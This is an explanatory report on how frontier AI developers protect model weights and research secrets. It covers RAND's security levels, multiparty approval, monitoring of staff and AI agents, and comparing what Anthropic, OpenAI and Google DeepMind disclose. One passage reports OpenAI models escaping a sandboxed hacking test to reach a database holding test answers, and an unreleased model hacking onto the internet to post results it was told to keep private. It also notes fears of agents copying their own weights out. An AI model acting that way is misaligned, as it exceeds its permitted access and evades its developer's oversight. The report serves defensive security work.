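# Unequal internal security at frontier AI developers, and what outsiders can know about it

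## What a frontier developer has to protect, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability currently available. Its internal security is the set of measures that keep its models and the knowledge behind them under its control, from guards at the data centre to rules on which employees may open which files. Some developers say that no single employee can copy their most valuable files, and that they monitor the people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks autonomously) working inside the company. Little or no such information is public about other developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have these protections.

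Most of the discussion concerns six companies. Anthropic's *Announcements* presents Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both dated 9 November 2026, as the company's most capable models for hard technical work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model and GPT-6.2 Sol as its model for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It released both on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and added Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in the field for Llama, a family of models that it let outsiders download. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes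 the Grok models; some reports from 2026 call it SpaceXAI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with its models V3 and R1, which are also free to download.

### Model weights

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, step by step, until the model's answers improve. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, singled them out because they are the product of everything costly in a model's development, including computing, data and improvements in method. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout in which the numbers belong, to run the model. RAND put the cost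 of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

When customers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse their requests, keep logs or close their accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's hardware. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same underlying model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Fable has safeguards against dangerous cyber and biological work, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to vetted organisations. To the extent that this difference lies in filters and access rules around the model, it lasts only while Anthropic runs it. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting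 security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, but vetting would not restrict someone who stole a copy. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. Duplicates of a file are identical and cost almost nothing to make, and the developer cannot know how many exist. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

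Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Most work with a model never requires anyone to read out the full weights, so a developer can put them behind narrow software interfaces. It can also add multiparty control, a technically enforced rule that at least two authorised people must approve a sensitive action.

### Research secrets and unreleased models

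A developer also has to protect its know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to "algorithmic insights", the new methods and design knowledge that make AI systems markedly better or cheaper. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and copies of it are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call.

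Algorithmic ideas are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen training method is of little direct use to a thief without computing power, data and engineers, though they might sell it. A well-equipped rival could apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of how far ideas can substitute for hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks while reportedly needing about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They caution that DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and that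 analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They do not claim that DeepSeek stole any algorithms.

A developer also has to guard models that the public has never seen. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release and with fewer safeguards. In 2024, RAND listed it as one of five environments in which a model needs protection, along with training, research, the public service and installations run by other organisations. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that researchers who test a new model often use a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the guardrails of the released version. An intruder who reached that variant would not have to remove those guardrails.

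Internal models also do a growing share of the work on their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. Tampering with an internal model could therefore affect the next one before anyone outside the company has heard of either. Small falsifications in research code are hard to catch because nobody yet knows the right answer.

### Closed and open weights

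The case for guarding weights applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, so their theft is no longer a concern. RAND left published models out of its report because it saw no value in securing particular copies of them.

The developer of an open-weight model still has plenty to protect. The weights are secret until release, and a leak before then would prevent the company from deciding whether to publish them and which tests to run first. Someone who broke into the training systems could alter a model that thousands of people would download and build on. Internal agents can misuse their access whatever the company plans to do with the finished model. Published weights can also make some secrets more useful to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods for improving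 a model after its main training are often cheap, so a small team that obtained one could apply it to a public model instead of training its own.

Developers decide whether to make each model open separately. A company may publish one model and keep a stronger one in-house, so the label "open" is weak evidence of what Meta or DeepSeek has to protect.

### Outside attackers, insiders and AI agents

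An outside attacker has no legitimate access and has to break in by exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or bribing an insider. Some copying needs no break-in. In distillation, for example, an outsider trains a model on the answers of another developer's model to reproduce part of its ability. CNA reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that wanted to distill its models.

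An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a company's systems, including contractors and people whose accounts an attacker has taken over. Precautions against disloyal staff therefore also hinder outsiders who pose as staff. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Transformer raises the possibility that an employee, instead of carrying the weights out personally, could hijack a well-behaved AI and use it to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

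AI agents can also overstep their limits without a malicious person directing them. OpenAI disclosed two such incidents within days of each other in July 2026. In one, a more capable unreleased model and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails were taking a test of hacking ability when they escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model was told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

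Both incidents involved agents that crossed a boundary their developer had set, though neither was a theft of weights. Control researchers fear a larger breach of the same kind, in which an agent copies its own weights and the company's research code to a server the company does not control.

### RAND's five levels

A 2024 RAND report gave developers and governments a common scale for distinguishing security that can keep out a hobbyist from security that can keep out an intelligence service. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the model weights. These fall into nine groups and range from exploiting unpatched software and exposed passwords to planting job candidates and staging armed break-ins. Some are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control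 of a device. The experts then estimated how feasible each technique was for each of five classes of attacker, labeled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to those classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

| Level | What one operation by such an attacker can draw on | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
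| SL2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A leading state pursuing one of its top priorities |

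Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the protections in dispute between developers. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses them by reducing the number of people with access to the weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and monitoring those actions. At SL4, a developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL5, it keeps weights not in production use on a completely isolated network. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

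RAND ranked attackers by the people, time and money they have, so an AI agent has no obvious place in the table. The closest match is the insider in the SL3 row, who also has legitimate access. But an agent may be a far better hacker than any disgruntled employee, and a company may run many agents at once. A system at SL3 is therefore not necessarily safe from its own agents.

The scale is also less precise than its numbering suggests. RAND offered it for rough calibration and said it was neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Much of the analysis assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer has a considerably harder task in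 a country whose intelligence services use state power domestically. Strong security in one place also does not make up for weakness in another, since an attacker can steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Most of the vectors carry over from the 2024 list, but six are specific to know-how, including former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The main remedy is to divide knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. Internal AI tools complicate this, since a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may show employees things they aren't authorised to see. A company can reasonably choose different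 levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a single number for the company's security may mislead.

Engineers have begun to work out what a data centre would need to meet SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force brings together more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and national security leaders, to write a technical standard. The first revision of the draft standard, from 2026, concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware purchases and trained organisations. The drafters want SL5 to be within reach by 2028 or 2029, and the task force wants American developers to be able to activate it within three to six months of deciding to. It says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and it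 expects that, without a change of course, AI systems will probably be automating AI research before any developer reaches that level.

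## How multiparty control and internal monitoring work

Multiparty control, the two-person rule for sensitive actions, is also called "dual authorization" or "two-person control". *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses both names and presents the rule as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. The rule depends on the expectation that two authorised people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. This expectation also appears in *CC Separation of Duties*, a guideline from the Missouri Office of Administration for that state's agencies.

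Under multiparty control, the system itself refuses a request until a second person agrees. A written policy telling engineers to ask a colleague before copying anything would not qualify, since an engineer could ignore it. Google, whose engineers discuss the technique in a handbook on secure systems, also values it for catching honest mistakes and making outside attacks harder. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account needs a second account, or a request that looks harmless to a reviewer.

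Internal monitoring means recording and reviewing what staff and AI agents do on a developer's own systems. It can reveal actions that nobody asked permission to take, but possibly only after they have caused damage.

### One request to copy the weights

Suppose a developer is opening a new data centre and an engineer has to install a copy of a model's weights there. She files a request that names the model, the destination, the reason and the number of copies. The system authenticates her, which means verifying who she is. An ordinary system would then either authorise the request or deny it. Google's engineers describe multiparty control as one way for a system to return "maybe" instead, so that the outcome depends on an additional check.

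The request then goes to the approvers. For a full copy of the weights at SL3, RAND recommends that several approvers, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, decide on each copy separately. Google prefers narrow requests to broad ones because approvers need to understand what they are approving. An approver knows what will happen if the request is to copy one model to one named data centre, but has to guess what an engineer will do with a day of administrator rights.

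If the approvers agree, the engineer receives permission for that action alone, and the permission expires after a set time. If it didn't expire, anyone who later took over her account could use it. RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access at SL3. Withdrawing access early may not take effect immediately. NIST notes that when an administrator removes someone from an authorised group, that person may keep access to a file until they next try to open it.

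The developer also needs a way to withhold the weights from anyone without the approvals. In a software workflow, the program that controls the storage releases the weights only if the approvals are valid. With split knowledge, a cryptographic method, the developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people, none of whom can decrypt them alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 task force's draft, allows either method for operations on the weights. Software is easier to build and adapt, but anyone who can rewrite the program can remove the check. With split knowledge, an administrator who got past the program would have only an encrypted file.

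The parts of the key must be combined before the model can run, so the machine where this happens needs protection too. For SL4, RAND proposes confidential computing, in which a sealed-off part of the processor generates and keeps the key and runs only code that auditors have checked in advance. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was important, although it was not yet ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial AI chips still fell short of SL5, and that the chipmakers' security models did not cover physical attacks.

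Finally, the system logs who asked, who approved, what the engineer copied and when. Investigators can rely on the log only if a wrongdoer cannot rewrite it. From SL2 upwards, RAND calls for logs that the system can add to but nobody can edit. At SL4, records go to a separate network over a physically one-way link, so no command can travel back to change them.

Most real systems also have an emergency bypass because the approval system can itself fail, for example if a faulty update locks out every engineer during an outage. If the bypass is loosely guarded, people can use it to avoid even strict approvals. Google, which calls the bypass a "breakglass" mechanism, advises restricting it to a small operations team, allowing some uses only from physically guarded rooms, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. NIST likewise provides for an audited override in defined emergencies.

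### Similar safeguards with other purposes

Companies often describe their security with terms that sound similar to multiparty control. The measures below are useful, but a company could have all of them and still let one employee copy the weights.

| Safeguard | What it does | Why it does not replace multiparty control |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Verifies a person's identity with more than one proof, such as a password and a hardware key | One genuine employee can supply all the proofs |
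| Least privilege | Gives each person only the permissions their job requires | Some jobs require access to the weights |
| Separation of duties | Divides a process among roles so that no one controls all of it | Someone may be able to do serious harm within one role |
| Code review | Has a colleague check a change to software before it takes effect | Copying a file need not involve any change to software |
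| Secure multi-party computation | Lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their data to each other | It concerns the secrecy of data during a calculation and does not decide who may act |

Separation of duties comes closest to multiparty control. For example, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces NIST's guidance, the security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. This makes it harder for an access administrator to hide misconduct, but it does not require the administrator to get anyone's approval before acting.

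Google also treats access approvals, code reviews and configuration change reviews as separate kinds of peer review. They overlap in the program that enforces multiparty control, which is itself code, so a developer has to require a second person's approval for changes to it as well.

### What RAND recommends at each level

RAND's benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 rely on least privilege, multi-factor login and logging, and include no multiparty control over weights. At SL2, a company should use hardware security keys for sensitive actions and either prevent stray copies of the weights or search its network for them regularly. A company could meet all of these recommendations while fully trusting each authorised engineer.

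Multiparty control begins at SL3, where several people must approve each full copy of the weights and at least two must approve any update to sensitive code, including the software that controls access to the weights. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the rule on code updates by forcing a change through, opening the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which can delay them significantly.

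The same level limits how many people can make such requests. RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Researchers would notice the restrictions, since RAND found that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give users full access to the weights.

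At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and applying it. This gives other staff time to spot a malicious change that an attacker has proposed and approved overnight from several hijacked devices. Guards and electronic systems should also prevent any individual or pair from reaching the hardware without further approval. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone. Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one approver of any operation on the weights should come from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff groups.

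METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found "weight security" measures in 11 of 12 published safety frameworks, but the term covers any information security measure that keeps unauthorised people away from weights. The term alone is therefore weak evidence that a company has multiparty control.

### How much a second person helps

A simple calculation shows why a developer might accept the delay. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the risk at any company. Suppose *n* = 100 people have access, and each has a probability *p* = 0.1% of turning corrupt or falling under an attacker's control in a given year. Assume for now that these events are independent, and that any such person who can take the weights does so.

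| Arrangement | Formula for the yearly risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person can copy the weights | 1 − (1 − p)^n | about 9.5% |
| Copying takes two wrongdoers | 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1) | about 0.5% |
| Copying takes two people, but an honest approver wrongly agrees with probability q = 0.2 | 1 − (1 − p)^n − (1 − q)np(1 − p)^(n−1) | about 2.3% |

The chance that all 100 people stay honest and keep control of their accounts is (1 − p)^n, or about 90.5%. In the other 9.5% of years there is at least one wrongdoer, and one is enough for a theft if nobody else has to approve. The chance of exactly one wrongdoer is np(1 − p)^(n−1), or about 9.1%. An honest approver who always refused would stop the theft in all of those years, leaving only the 0.5% with two or more wrongdoers.

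The last row includes approvers' mistakes. An honest but busy colleague who approves one bad request in five adds 1.8 percentage points to the risk, almost four times as much as all the years with two or more wrongdoers add. In this example, a developer would gain more by improving its reviews than by requiring a third signature from someone just as busy. It would also have to treat a refused request as a warning, because if the wrongdoer could quietly try five different approvers, at least one would agree about 67% of the time, and the yearly risk would rise to about 6.6%.

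Reducing the number of people with access also helps, especially under a two-person rule. For small risks, the chance of at least one wrongdoer is roughly *np*, while the chance of at least two is roughly (*np*)²/2. If only 20 people can copy the weights, as RAND recommends at SL3, the single-person risk falls to about 2%, a fifth of its former level, and the risk from two wrongdoers falls to about 0.02%, a twenty-fifth of its former level. If approvers still make a mistake one time in five, the total risk is about 0.4%.

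### What breaks the calculation

The 0.5% figure assumes that employees act independently, but people who work together are not independent. A wrongdoer may persuade a friend, and a foreign intelligence service may recruit or threaten two employees. If a lone wrongdoer could win over an accomplice one time in ten, collusion would add about 0.9 percentage points to the risk, more than the original 0.5%. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. With rotation, a wrongdoer cannot count on a particular friend being on duty, but it does little to stop an attacker who has several employees under pressure.

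Shared equipment can also let an attacker compromise several approvers, even if they have never met. Google identifies a common weakness in large organisations, where all the approvers use the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into several. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw gives an attacker control of every workstation. The yearly risk under the two-wrongdoer rule then rises from about 0.5% to about 1.5%, and most of it comes from the flaw. Adding more approvers with the same equipment would barely change the result.

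For very risky operations, Google's engineers recommend a further check they call three-factor authorization, in which the person making the request confirms it on a separate, specially secured phone. This protects against a compromised workstation but not against an employee who means to steal the weights, since that employee also holds the phone. A developer worried about both threats therefore needs a second person's approval as well as the separate device.

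An order from above also defeats independence. Google warns that an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague, or someone standing beside their desk. If the approver always obeys a certain person, *q* equals 1 for that person's requests, and the two-person rule protects no better than a one-person rule.

Administrators who can change the enforcing software on their own are the most direct threat because they don't need an approver. If a company has five of them in addition to the 100 people in the example, and each also has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, they roughly double the risk under the two-wrongdoer rule, from 0.5% to 1%. Central control of permissions makes this threat more likely to matter. Google praises shared authorization software because a single configuration change can add multiparty approval to many services at once, but a single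 unreviewed change could presumably also remove it.

This is why RAND's rule about sensitive code is needed alongside its rule about copies. RAND also recommends keeping a secured reference version of the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing the running versions with it. These comparisons would reveal changes an administrator made without approval.

### What a developer can monitor

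Monitoring **data that leaves the network** helps defenders because frontier weights are large. At SL3, RAND recommends automatic alarms for jumps in traffic volume, unusually long connections, large amounts of output that isn't readable text, and other departures from normal patterns. It also recommends that people examine a sample of the traffic. At SL4, the developer instead defines a small set of well-understood kinds of communication, and anything else raises an alarm until someone has explained it.

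Some experts also favour honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Opening the file triggers an alarm. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective.

Research secrets are much harder to monitor this way because they can leak without any data crossing the company's network. Participants in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states.

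Monitoring staff means tracking how people use their access, and it may extend to their conduct at work. NIST recommends looking for atypical account use, such as activity at times or from places unusual for that person. RAND's programme at SL3 includes background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. It also calls for the company to tell employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, because knowing this may deter misuse.

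Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of convicted employees who had taken information out of their organisations. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. Such observations only help a developer if employees know how to report them and someone investigates. Monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, and NIST advises organisations to assess the privacy risks because the data may reveal things about employees that nobody previously knew. Thiergart and colleagues propose monitoring people more intensively as their access grows, which would limit the heaviest surveillance to those who could do the most damage.

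Monitoring **AI agents** means recording the commands they run, the files they open, the outside services they contact and the messages they exchange. These records may be far too long for people to read, so a developer can have another AI model review them and flag suspicious ones for staff. The developer can also hold an agent's action until the check is complete. Agents have no private lives, which removes one objection to recording everything they do. But their behaviour may change whenever the developer installs a new model, so a baseline for normal behaviour can quickly go out of date.

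Guidance on AI agents is less developed than guidance on staff. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a distinct insider threat. They expect the defences against hostile states to help substantially, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

### Coverage, detection and timely response

A monitoring system prevents a theft only if it observes the relevant activity, recognises it as suspicious and leads someone to intervene in time. Engineers can give each step a probability. Coverage is the chance that the wrongful activity takes place where the system is watching. Detection is the chance that the system flags the activity, given that it is watching. Timely response is the chance that the company stops the activity before the harm is complete, given an alarm. Each probability applies only to the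 cases that survived the step before, so the chance of success is their product:

coverage × detection × timely response = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5

These numbers are again only illustrative. Although each is fairly high, multiplying them shows that only about half of all attempts would be stopped. Improving timely response would help more than improving coverage. Raising timely response from 0.7 to 0.9 would lift the result to about 0.65, compared with 0.56 from raising coverage from 0.9 to 1.0.

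Coverage depends largely on what the company has connected to the monitoring system. A forgotten server is not covered, however good the alarms are elsewhere. This is why RAND regards keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

A more sensitive detection system would catch more real attempts but might raise so many false alarms that investigators miss the real ones. If staff and agents perform 100,000 harmless actions a day and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of them, someone has to look into 100 false alarms every day. Restricting what people and programs can do reduces the problem, because unusual actions then stand out. RAND makes this point about SL4 devices, whose software is so limited that the security team can aggressively investigate every unexpected event.

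A company has to stop a theft before the copy leaves, because it cannot recall the copy afterward. At SL2, RAND expects qualified staff to be available around the clock. At SL3, it recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. NIST says a company should set a time limit for disabling the account of anyone who poses a significant risk.

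Limiting the speed of outgoing data gives the response team more time. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte set of weights would take about 285 years to send. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less, but even a tenth would take more than 28 years. Some of its experts thought such limits highly useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and severely hamper legitimate work.

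Monitoring may be much less likely to detect a copy that an approver has mistakenly signed off, because the copy will look legitimate to the monitoring system. In the two illustrations, multiparty control leaves a yearly risk of 2.3%, and monitoring stops half of attempts. If monitoring worked equally well on every attempt, the two together would reduce the yearly risk to about 1.1%. If detection fell from 0.8 to 0.2 for mistakenly approved copies, monitoring would stop only about 13% of those attempts, and the yearly risk would be about 2.0%. Developers can reduce this problem by having people outside the approval process recheck some approved requests. Google suggests independent audits of all approvals of certain types, or of a percentage of them.

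### An executive who orders the approval

Suppose a chief executive wants a private copy of the weights and tells a subordinate to approve the request. If the subordinate obeys, the request has two genuine approvals and the software will allow it. But the executive still has to involve another person and leave a record. That may deter some executives, and a later investigator could start with that person and the record.

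More approvers would help only if at least one could safely refuse. Google proposes letting engineers who feel pressured to approve something refer it afterwards to a security or investigations team. The referral may come too late to prevent copying, and the team may report to the executive who applied the pressure. At SL4, RAND would give the security team a veto, "formally and in practice", over network, product and work environment decisions that could weaken security. It also recommends clear instructions for contacting outside bodies about suspected illegitimate access, for example the FBI if a senior official is involved. Monitoring has the same weakness if the executive can order staff to close an alert, so its records need to be outside the executive's control.

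Neither protection can do much if the whole leadership agrees on the action. Making the copy is then an official company decision, and multiparty control exists to carry out such decisions correctly. Employees might still refuse or alert someone outside, but that depends on their judgement and courage.

### An AI agent with an employee's credentials

An AI agent often works through the account of the employee who started it, so the system may be unable to tell which of them is acting. NIST's access rules cover "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users themselves, so in principle an agent has only the rights those rules give it. In practice, it may inherit all of the employee's permissions, including many that its task does not require.

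Multiparty control handles this case well as long as the second approver is a person with a separate account who examines the request. The agent can request a copy of the weights but cannot approve its own request. The protection weakens if the approver also has an agent that can act in their name, because both accounts could then approve a request without either person having made a decision. If both agents run on the same model, a fault in that model could affect both.

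A developer can reduce the danger by giving each agent its own identity, with narrow and temporary permissions, and by accepting approvals only from people. Hardware security keys help ensure that approvals come from people because many require a physical touch, which shows that someone was present but not that the person understood the request. Separate identities also improve monitoring. If an employee's account is suddenly active all night, the cause might be an intruder or an agent working through a long task, and the security team can only tell quickly if the agent's actions are recorded under its own identity.

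### Misuse without copying

An employee could misuse a model without stealing its weights. Someone with legitimate access to an internal model could ask it to find security flaws in another organisation's systems, and an executive could use it to gain a hidden advantage over rivals or colleagues. Because the weights stay on the company's servers, the rule about copies doesn't apply and alarms for large data transfers don't go off.

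RAND's report mainly addresses theft and largely leaves out the misuse of legitimate interfaces. The secure hardware it proposes for SL5 would make the weights almost impossible to extract, but it would not prevent someone from abusing the permitted ways of using the model. At SL3, RAND does recommend that a sufficiently capable model have no separate interface exempt from the usual limits and monitoring. The monitoring should look for dangerous or hostile requests and combine evidence across a user's sessions, since each session may look harmless alone.

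Developers could extend multiparty control to a few decisions about use, such as removing a model's safeguards, granting access to an unguarded version or starting a very large number of agents. They could hardly require a second approval for every question a researcher asks, so day-to-day protection would depend mostly on monitoring what people ask the model to do and what it does in response. Such monitoring is harder inside a frontier developer than in most places, because some employees have the job of testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their legitimate requests may look just like misuse, and a reviewer needs to know what work the company has assigned them in order to tell the two apart.

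## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish documents about how they protect their models. Some statements in these documents are plans, which a company can postpone or drop. Others are claims of practice, meaning the company says a measure is already in place. Published results of outside tests would be stronger evidence, but the documents discussed below don't include any for the items in the table.

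| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person's approval for access to weights | Claim of practice | Claim of practice for unreleased models | Possible measure at a higher security level |
| Limits on outgoing data | Claim of practice, called preliminary | Claim of practice | Possible measure at a higher security level |
| Protection against insiders | Claim of practice, excluding insiders who can reach the weights | Claim of practice | Claim of practice for background checks and access restrictions |
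| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Claim of practice for coding agents; plan for all critical development work | Claim of practice, expanded in August 2026 | Plan that depends on a risk assessment |

Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to having outside confirmation of its internal security. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists four security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which require audits against general standards. It also mentions outside audits of the new controls' design, which led to "important suggestions" for improvement. A reader can't learn from either the certifications or the description of these audits whether an auditor ever tried to obtain the model weights without a second person's approval.

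### Who can open the weights

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 with the launch of Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model needed the standard.

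In October 2024, Anthropic planned to introduce two-person approval for access to model weights. The text from that date, labelled non-binding, is kept on a web page that records the history of its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025, Anthropic described a working system in which an employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

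Anthropic's two-party control does not guarantee that an employee acting alone cannot copy the weights. The second party authorises access for a limited period, so someone with an hour's access might make more than one copy. RAND's SL3 benchmark instead calls for several people to decide on each full copy. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work. It did not specify which controls had exceptions, so two-party control may have been one of them.

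An administrator who could rewrite the approval software alone could get around its controls. Anthropic said it required additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, while RAND's benchmark is two approvers for every update to sensitive code. Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves engineers time, but the company must then also secure the model that reviews the changes.

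OpenAI makes a similar claim about its unreleased models. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists multi-party approval for access grants among the company's controls on weights, and separately lists multi-party approval for infrastructure changes. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that staff request roles through a service called AccessManager, where GPT-4 suggests suitably narrow ones. A request then needs multi-party approval only if the policy for that role requires it.

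Approving a role protects less than approving each use of it, because a person may keep the role long after anyone last checked whether they need it. The difference is larger when roles last longer. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models OpenAI ran in 2026, so the post is weak evidence of current practice. In a document on security for its partnerships with countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will get the access it restricts there without its "direct approval", but one manager could give that approval on the company's behalf.

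Google DeepMind's wording is more tentative. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each critical capability level, meaning a point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. Measures to prevent "unilateral access" first appear at security level 3, which Google DeepMind recommends for models that have substantially accelerated AI development. It says only that this level "may include" them.

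The company also says its levels align with RAND's goals and principles, but not with RAND's list of concrete measures. An announcement that a Gemini model had reached level 3 would therefore not establish that two people must approve copying its weights. Google's engineers know the technique, since they wrote the handbook guidance on it described earlier, but that guidance is general and does not show who can copy Gemini's weights. Google DeepMind also says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends. The framework does not show whether the company has multiparty control.

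### Data leaving the network

Anthropic said in 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the environments where its weights reside. It reported that setting the limits had already improved detection and response, because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic hoped to achieve the main benefit over time, by lowering the limits until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed.

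A hypothetical example shows why this takes time. Suppose a group of servers sends customers a million tokens a second, which is 4 megabytes a second at about four bytes per token. A thief who could hide an equal amount of traffic in that flow could copy out a one-terabyte set of weights in less than three days. Tight limits on outgoing traffic are much easier to set in a research environment that serves no customers, but they protect the weights only if no other copy is kept under looser limits.

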